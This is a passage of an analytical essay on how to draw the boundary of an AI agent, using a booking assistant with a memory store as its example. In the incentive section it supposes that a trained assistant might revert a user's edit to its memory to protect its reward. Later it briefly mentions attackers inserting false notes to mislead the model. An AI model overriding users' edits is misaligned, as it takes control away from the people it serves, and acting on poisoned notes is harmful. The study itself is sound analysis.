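This fits the idea of the store as a memory better than Frame 3 does, since the agent fills the store for its own later use. But the algorithm gives the store the same label as the seat $X$, because both are chance variables that the agent's decisions affect. The label therefore doesn't distinguish a note the agent leaves for itself from a seat the airline gives a customer.

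### A separate model to manage the store

Some systems use a separate model to manage the memory. Suppose one company's model writes the notes, another company's model books the seats, and each company trains its model on the same reward. The graph and the experimental results are the same as in the last example, so the algorithm again finds one agent.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this failure for agents with a shared utility. In their example, a human and a robot both want to satisfy the human's preferences, which the human knows but the robot has to infer from what the human does. The algorithm correctly finds how the rules depend on each other but assigns all the decisions to one agent.

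They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help tell such agents apart. An agent has sufficient recall if there are no loops among its own decision rules. The booking example has a loop because the best way to write a note depends on how the answering step reads it, and the best way to read a note depends on how the writing step wrote it. For example, the writing step can use "aisle" to mean "window" if the answering step reads it that way.

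If a revised algorithm required every agent to have sufficient recall, it would split writing and answering into two agents. This would be right for the two companies' models. But the loop is also there when one frozen model does both jobs, because the model keeps nothing between calls and must interpret its own note from the text alone. The revision would split that model into two agents too, and the store would then look like a channel for messages between them rather than one agent's memory.

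### Incentives and the store

People draw these graphs partly to work out what an agent has an incentive to influence. In graphical incentive analysis, an agent can have an instrumental incentive to control a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. In Frame 1, the seat lies on such a path, so the analysis correctly shows that the assistant has an incentive to control which seat the user gets. Frame 2 describes the same software but contains no decisions, so the analysis shows no incentives.

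Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar error, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to them, in graphs of the actor and critic. A modeler who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the actor and critic together are trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues also warn that the analysis is reliable only when no rule other than a decision rule has incoming arrows from other rules. Frame 3 violates this condition. The store's recommendation is a chance variable, but its rule responds to the preferred seat, the airline's handling of seats and the model's answers. The labeled graph doesn't record these arrows, so when their third algorithm converts it back into a mechanised graph, the result would have no arrows into the store's rule.

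The missing arrows can hide an incentive. In Frame 3, the recommendation comes before the answer, so it is not on a path from the decision to the utility, and the analysis finds no incentive to control the store. This may be correct if the developers reward each booking separately. If they reward the total over many bookings, the graph of a single booking looks the same, but the model gains by choosing answers that make the store's later recommendations more accurate.

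The graph with trained writing meets the condition. The store keeps whatever note it receives, so its rule doesn't depend on any other rule, and only the rules for writing and answering adapt. The store's content lies on the path from writing to the reward, so under this analysis the agent has an instrumental incentive to control it. If a user edits a note and the edit lowers the reward, an assistant trained like this may have a reason to change it back.

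## Extra rules that would pick one boundary

The tests so far don't settle where the booking assistant's memory store belongs, but an extra rule might. Counting the variables at the interface didn't work, because the result changed with how modelers represented the same edits. Other rules use quantities an engineer can measure, such as the store's response time or how much larger the model would have to be without the store.

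### Access speed

In *Memory in the Loop*, Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi propose a rule based on speed. A store is eligible to be an agent's working memory if reading from it and writing to it take little time compared with a reasoning step (one call to the model). It becomes working memory if the software also consults it routinely. They base this rule on the notebook argument, treating its requirement of constant, easy access as a limit on delay.

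Suppose a designer allows memory to take up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the agent's total time. If each step takes $r$ seconds of reasoning and each lookup takes $c$ seconds, the agent can afford at most

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

lookups per step. Khan and Lipizzi set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $r$ to one second. If the store runs inside the agent's own program, along with the software that turns text into vectors, a lookup takes about 117 microseconds and the agent can afford 953 per step. If the store is in the cloud and a network service produces the vectors, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds. The agent can then afford only 0.36 lookups per step, so it can't check its memory every time it reasons.

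To find out whether speed affects what an agent does, they had a model sort 24 security alerts, six per turn. Twelve were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts, and the model could see only its last four exchanges. Before the system investigated an alert, separate code checked the store for an earlier investigation of the same problem. These checks could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. The table gives the average results for two small OpenAI models, each tested on five sets of alerts.

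| Added delay per check | Checks that fit the time limit, per run | Repeated investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8 to 9 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

The store's answers were correct at every speed, so the extra repeats came entirely from checks that the system had no time to make. The largest effect follows partly from the test's design, since a check that takes 110 milliseconds can't finish within a 100-millisecond limit. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the limit to 500 milliseconds for one of the models, repeats at the slowest speed fell from 7.2 to 1.6. A system that read the store once at the start of each turn and made no further checks repeated 0.4 to 0.6 investigations on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the fastest version. The booking assistant also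 searches its store once per message, so a faster store might make little difference to it. Khan discloses that he developed the store they tested.

Speed also doesn't ensure that an agent uses its store. In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, a user planning a trip stated five requirements and later asked the agent to list them. The agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast store but read it only once per conversation, with a search that returned at most eight items. Every requirement they failed to list was in the store. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be working memory, but they don't claim that this store was.

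Khan and Lipizzi also discuss an objection from the philosophers Adams and Aizawa, who argued in 2001 that no measurement of how tightly a resource is coupled to a thinker can show that it is part of the thinking. A nurse doesn't become part of the surgeon, however quickly she hands over the instruments. Khan and Lipizzi reply that their claim is only about roles. Researchers already call the text in the prompt a model's working memory, and a store that the model can read within the same step does the same job. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that having the same role is enough to make the store part of the thinking, which Adams and Aizawa deny.

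Even if we accept the assumption, the rule doesn't give a single answer for the booking assistant. Suppose it uses the cloud store, with lookups of 312 milliseconds and one-second steps. It has time for 0.36 lookups per step, so the store isn't eligible. But if a turn contains five calls to the model and a modeler treats the whole turn as one step, the figure is 1.8 and the store qualifies. It also qualifies if the designer lets memory take 25% of the time instead of 10%, or if the operator switches to a model that takes three seconds per step. Khan and Lipizzi accept that changing the model's speed can change the result, because they think working memory is always relative to the speed of whatever uses it.

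A store that fails the rule may still be part of the agent. Otto takes seconds to find a page in his notebook, so by this formula it isn't working memory, but Khan and Lipizzi count it as part of his long-term memory. A note about aisle seats that goes unread for weeks also seems closer to long-term memory. The rule also doesn't restrict what a store contains. An airline timetable copied into the assistant's own program could pass, because it would be as fast to read as the notes and the software could check it before every booking.

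### Capacity saved

Martin and colleagues' grid experiment suggests another rule, that something counts as the agent's memory if the agent would need more internal capacity without it. Their definition compares an environment containing artifacts, which are observations that reveal something about the past, with a copy that has enough added randomness that no observation guarantees anything about the past. An agent in the first environment externalizes memory if no agent of the same design with equal or smaller capacity can perform as well in the copy.

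Martin and colleagues looked for a smaller program that did at least as well with an artifact as a larger one did without it. They ran each program 30 times per condition, with different random starting weights, and used a statistical test to decide whether a difference was real. A program with 16 weights per action and a visible path beat one with 64 weights per action and no path, so they estimate that the path replaced at most 48 weights per action. Without a path, no simple program with fewer than 256 weights could reach the goal.

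A program with 256 weights and a randomly generated path that led nowhere in particular did at least as well as one with 400 weights and no path. So did a program that saw a few geometric landmarks instead of a path. In a version closer to the booking assistant, the program left its own trail, which gradually faded. Programs with 256 weights again passed the test, but the evidence was weaker for programs with 400.

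The store would easily pass a rule like this, since the booking assistant chooses the right seat far more often with the note than without it. But the landmarks would also pass, although the program didn't put them there. A user who types her seat preference into every request would pass too, because she saves the assistant from having to remember it, so a rule that counts everything that saves capacity would make her part of the assistant.

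The meaning of capacity is also unclear for a frozen model. Martin and colleagues measure it in weights, which suits programs that keep learning while they run. The booking assistant's user stated her preference after training ended, so adding more frozen weights could not supply it. An engineer could instead measure capacity by the length of the prompt. If the user stated her preference 200 messages ago and messages average 50 words, the note replaces about 10,000 words of conversation in the prompt.

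The more basic problem is that internal capacity is whatever lies inside the boundary, so the modeler has to draw the boundary before measuring it. The same assistant has externalized some memory if the modeler places the store outside the boundary, but none if the store is inside and counts as internal capacity. Martin and colleagues are open about making this kind of choice. For example, they treat a robot's camera as a part of the environment that its designer controls. They conclude that memory can extend beyond an agent's boundary, which is a reason not to use memory to find the boundary.

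### What changes when the boundary moves

We need a rule for choosing between boundaries only if the choice changes something important. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what it changes in reinforcement learning. For example, a program that learns to play a video game often receives a shrunken copy of the screen. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then produces small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, because they use only the program's predictions for each recorded situation, and those predictions are the same numbers under either boundary.

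However, the optimal value function depends on the boundary. It gives the expected reward after each action under the best possible policy, which depends on what the agent can observe. The assumptions behind many proofs therefore also depend on the boundary.

Jiang illustrates this with two equally common situations and a single available action, which earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learning program can only predict 0.5 for both. If an earlier processing step merges the two situations and we count that step as part of the environment, the agent faces one situation in which the reward is a coin toss, and 0.5 is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees the program an expected reward of at least

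$$v^\star - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}.$$

$v^\star$ is the best achievable expected reward, which is 0.5. The constant $C$ depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. With unlimited data, $\epsilon$ is zero. $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average squared error of the best prediction the program can make. With the situations merged, this error is zero and the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. With them separate, the error is 0.25 and the theorem guarantees only at least −0.5, even though the program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

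Similarly, suppose a user of the booking assistant has never mentioned seats in a message but has entered her true preference on the settings page. She asks for her first flight. The software finds the note half the time, and the model follows the note if it receives one and guesses otherwise. She gets the right seat 75% of the time, wherever we draw the boundary.

- Under the store-outside boundary, the model can't know her preference when the search fails, so 75% is the best any agent could do. The assistant is optimal.
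- Under the store-inside boundary, her edit has already reached the agent, so the best possible agent would always choose correctly. The assistant falls short by 25 percentage points.

So the boundary determines whether a failed search is the agent's mistake or its bad luck. That matters to anyone assessing the assistant, but it doesn't tell us which boundary is right. We can't find out by watching more bookings either, because Jiang shows that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary.

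Rerunning the system still requires choosing a boundary. Jiang points out that there are several ways to return a system to an earlier state, and each one assumes a boundary. Suppose a tester wants to repeat a booking in which the search found the note. If she sends the model the same prompt, it will choose the right seat every time. If she restores the store and resends the user's message, the search may fail, and the success rate is 75%. The first method treats the prompt as the starting point, as the store-outside boundary does, while the second treats the search as part of the test.

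Jiang rewrites some proofs to avoid this dependence, replacing assumptions about individual situations with assumptions about averages over naturally collected data. Those proofs apply to the assistant whether the store is counted as part of it or as part of its environment, so an engineer who needs only this kind of performance guarantee could leave the boundary undecided.

### Boundaries inside a larger world

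Reinforcement learning usually starts with an agent and an environment as two separate things. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with a single world and treat the agent as a region of it. A region $F$ has a boundary $b(F)$ if the current states of the region and its boundary are enough to determine the region's next state:

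$$\omega'_F = \mathbb{T}_F\big(\omega_F,\, \omega_{b(F)}\big).$$

Here $\omega$ is the current state, $\omega'$ is the next one, and $\mathbb{T}_F$ is the rule for the region. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells, each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. Those neighbors are its boundary for one step ahead, and the 24 surrounding cells are its boundary for two steps ahead.

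One paper considers worlds where the same local rule applies everywhere and every finite region has a Markov blanket, so having one can't distinguish an agent from anything else. For an agent facing an environment, the paper adds the condition that the blanket of the agent's internal state must coincide with the agent's input. A boundary that leaves the store outside the agent meets this condition if the modeler lists the retrieved text as an input, and a boundary that includes the store meets it if she lists outside edits. If she lists only the user's messages, both fail. The condition helps catch missing inputs, as the earlier ban on direct influence does, but it doesn't choose between the two boundaries.

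Their paper also suggests a rule based on learning. They define an agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps as

$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{future behavior}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future behavior} \mid \text{past behavior}),$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior. Interactivity is high when future behavior is complex but past behavior makes it much easier to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent trying to maximize an approximate version of this measure does worse if it stops learning. A frozen model has stopped learning, while a model with a store still changes as it adds notes. Someone who thinks that an agent should keep adapting could therefore prefer the store-inside boundary.

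But the modeler has to supply this preference, since nothing about the booking assistant requires it to maximize interactivity. The preference also doesn't determine where she should stop expanding the boundary. The highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity, so she could raise that limit again by including the airline's reservation system. The interactivity experiments don't test memory stores, because the agents in them observe only their own actions.

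The usual definitions of agent and environment don't even determine which side is the agent. They define an agent as a rule that turns the history of an interaction into actions, and an environment as a rule that turns that history into observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The store receives notes and returns text, so by these definitions it could be the agent, and the model could be part of its environment.

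### Whether every frame is equally good

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that results like these are unavoidable, because whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame. They use "frame" more broadly than we have so far, to also include the boundary and the standards for what counts as a goal or as adaptation. They base their argument on four properties that a widely used definition requires of an agent.

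1. It is separate from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.
2. It is the source of its own actions. They take this from Kenton and colleagues, whose method can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another, as it did for the booking assistant.
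3. It has a goal. Almost any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
4. It adapts. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation if any change in output counts. If only a change in the policy counts, it doesn't adapt.

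The booking assistant's frozen model books an aisle seat when the prompt contains one note and a window seat when it contains another, so it adapts by the looser standard but not by the stricter one.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work. Their main point is convincing, since none of the tests we have considered could begin until someone had chosen variables and a boundary. They also call these choices arbitrary, which suggests that one frame is as good as another, but that doesn't follow from having to choose. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we've chosen, her speed isn't up to us, and everyone agrees on whether she reaches the dining car. Similarly, whether the store is inside the assistant may depend on the frame, but changing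 the note to "window" has the same effect on the next booking in every frame.

Some frames are also worse than others. A modeler who leaves out the settings page cannot explain why a note changed. Jiang describes a subtler case, which he calls "boundary 0". Any system with randomness is mathematically equivalent to one in which all the random events are settled at the start and everything afterwards is predictable. In the version of the assistant that keeps score, the airline gives the user the opposite of the seat requested 10% of the time. At boundary 0, the best possible agent would know in advance when this would happen, ask for the wrong seat on those occasions, and succeed every time. This description is mathematically correct, but it is useless as a standard for judging the assistant because no real assistant could have that information.

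Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest one could choose by predictive or explanatory power, following Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when that is a useful way to understand it.

**Choosing by prediction.** In the earlier example, the two notes are equally common and the assistant follows them nine times in ten. Including the note in the frame reduces the uncertainty per booking from one bit to 0.469 bits, so a modeler who wants accurate predictions should include it.

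This shows that the note belongs in the graph, not that it belongs in the agent. As with Ramstead's appeal to model evidence, moving the boundary within a graph doesn't change the graph's predictions. Adding a preference for simplicity may favor leaving out the store's variable, as in the first frame for the assistant that keeps score. How much detail a frame needs depends on what someone wants to predict. That frame's three variables are enough to show that the assistant learns to book the seat users prefer, but they would be little help to an engineer who wants to know what will happen when she copies the store to another model, because none of them represents the store.

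**Choosing by the question.** This seems to be the best of these rules, and researchers already do something similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model on its own may lack an ability that appears once it has tools and external storage, and that studies of AI cognition differ in whether they examine the model or the larger system. The same applies to the booking assistant:

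- If a user asks the company to delete everything its assistant knows about her, the store has to count as part of the assistant. Otherwise the company could say truthfully that the frozen model never learned anything about her and leave her notes where they are.
- If a security team wants to know whether an attacker could mislead the model by inserting a false note, the store is best treated as outside. The team can then examine retrieved text as an input, just as it examines messages.
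- If a developer is deciding whether to improve the search software or replace the model, she needs both boundaries, since comparing them shows how many errors come from failed searches.

Each answer has a reason behind it and could be wrong. For example, a security team that put the store inside the agent and then tested only the user's messages would miss the attack. But none of these answers is determinate in the sense we have been using, because the answer changes with the purpose even though the software is the same.

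A company could also abuse the rule by including the store when it advertises how well the assistant remembers customers, then leaving it out when it reports safety tests. Both descriptions might be accurate, but customers would be using a system that the tests hadn't covered. Two claims about "the agent" are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same boundary.

### How to report a verdict

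A modeler can report her choices along with the result. The earlier checklist for drawing a graph covers some of them, but the report should also include whether retraining counts as part of the system, which condition she tested, and what happened when she drew the system differently. The table gives such a report for the same-time test of the booking assistant, using the earlier figures. Without the row on redrawings, a reader would see one boundary pass and the other fail, and might conclude that the store is outside the agent.

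| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Variables | The user's preference, messages, retrieved text, the model's computation, answers, new notes, the store's content, outside edits |
| Time step | One operation of the software |
| Who can write to the store | The assistant's software, and the user through a settings page (no edits during the test) |
| Reset policy | No resets |
| Whether retraining counts | No, the weights are constant |
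| Condition tested | Independence of inside and outside given the blanket's present values, after the Lisbon request and before the answer |
| Result | Store-inside boundary fails, with a leak of 0.531 bits; store-outside boundary passes, with no leak |
| Redrawings tried | Treating everything from the first message to the Lisbon request as one step: both boundaries pass |
| Verdict | Not determinate |
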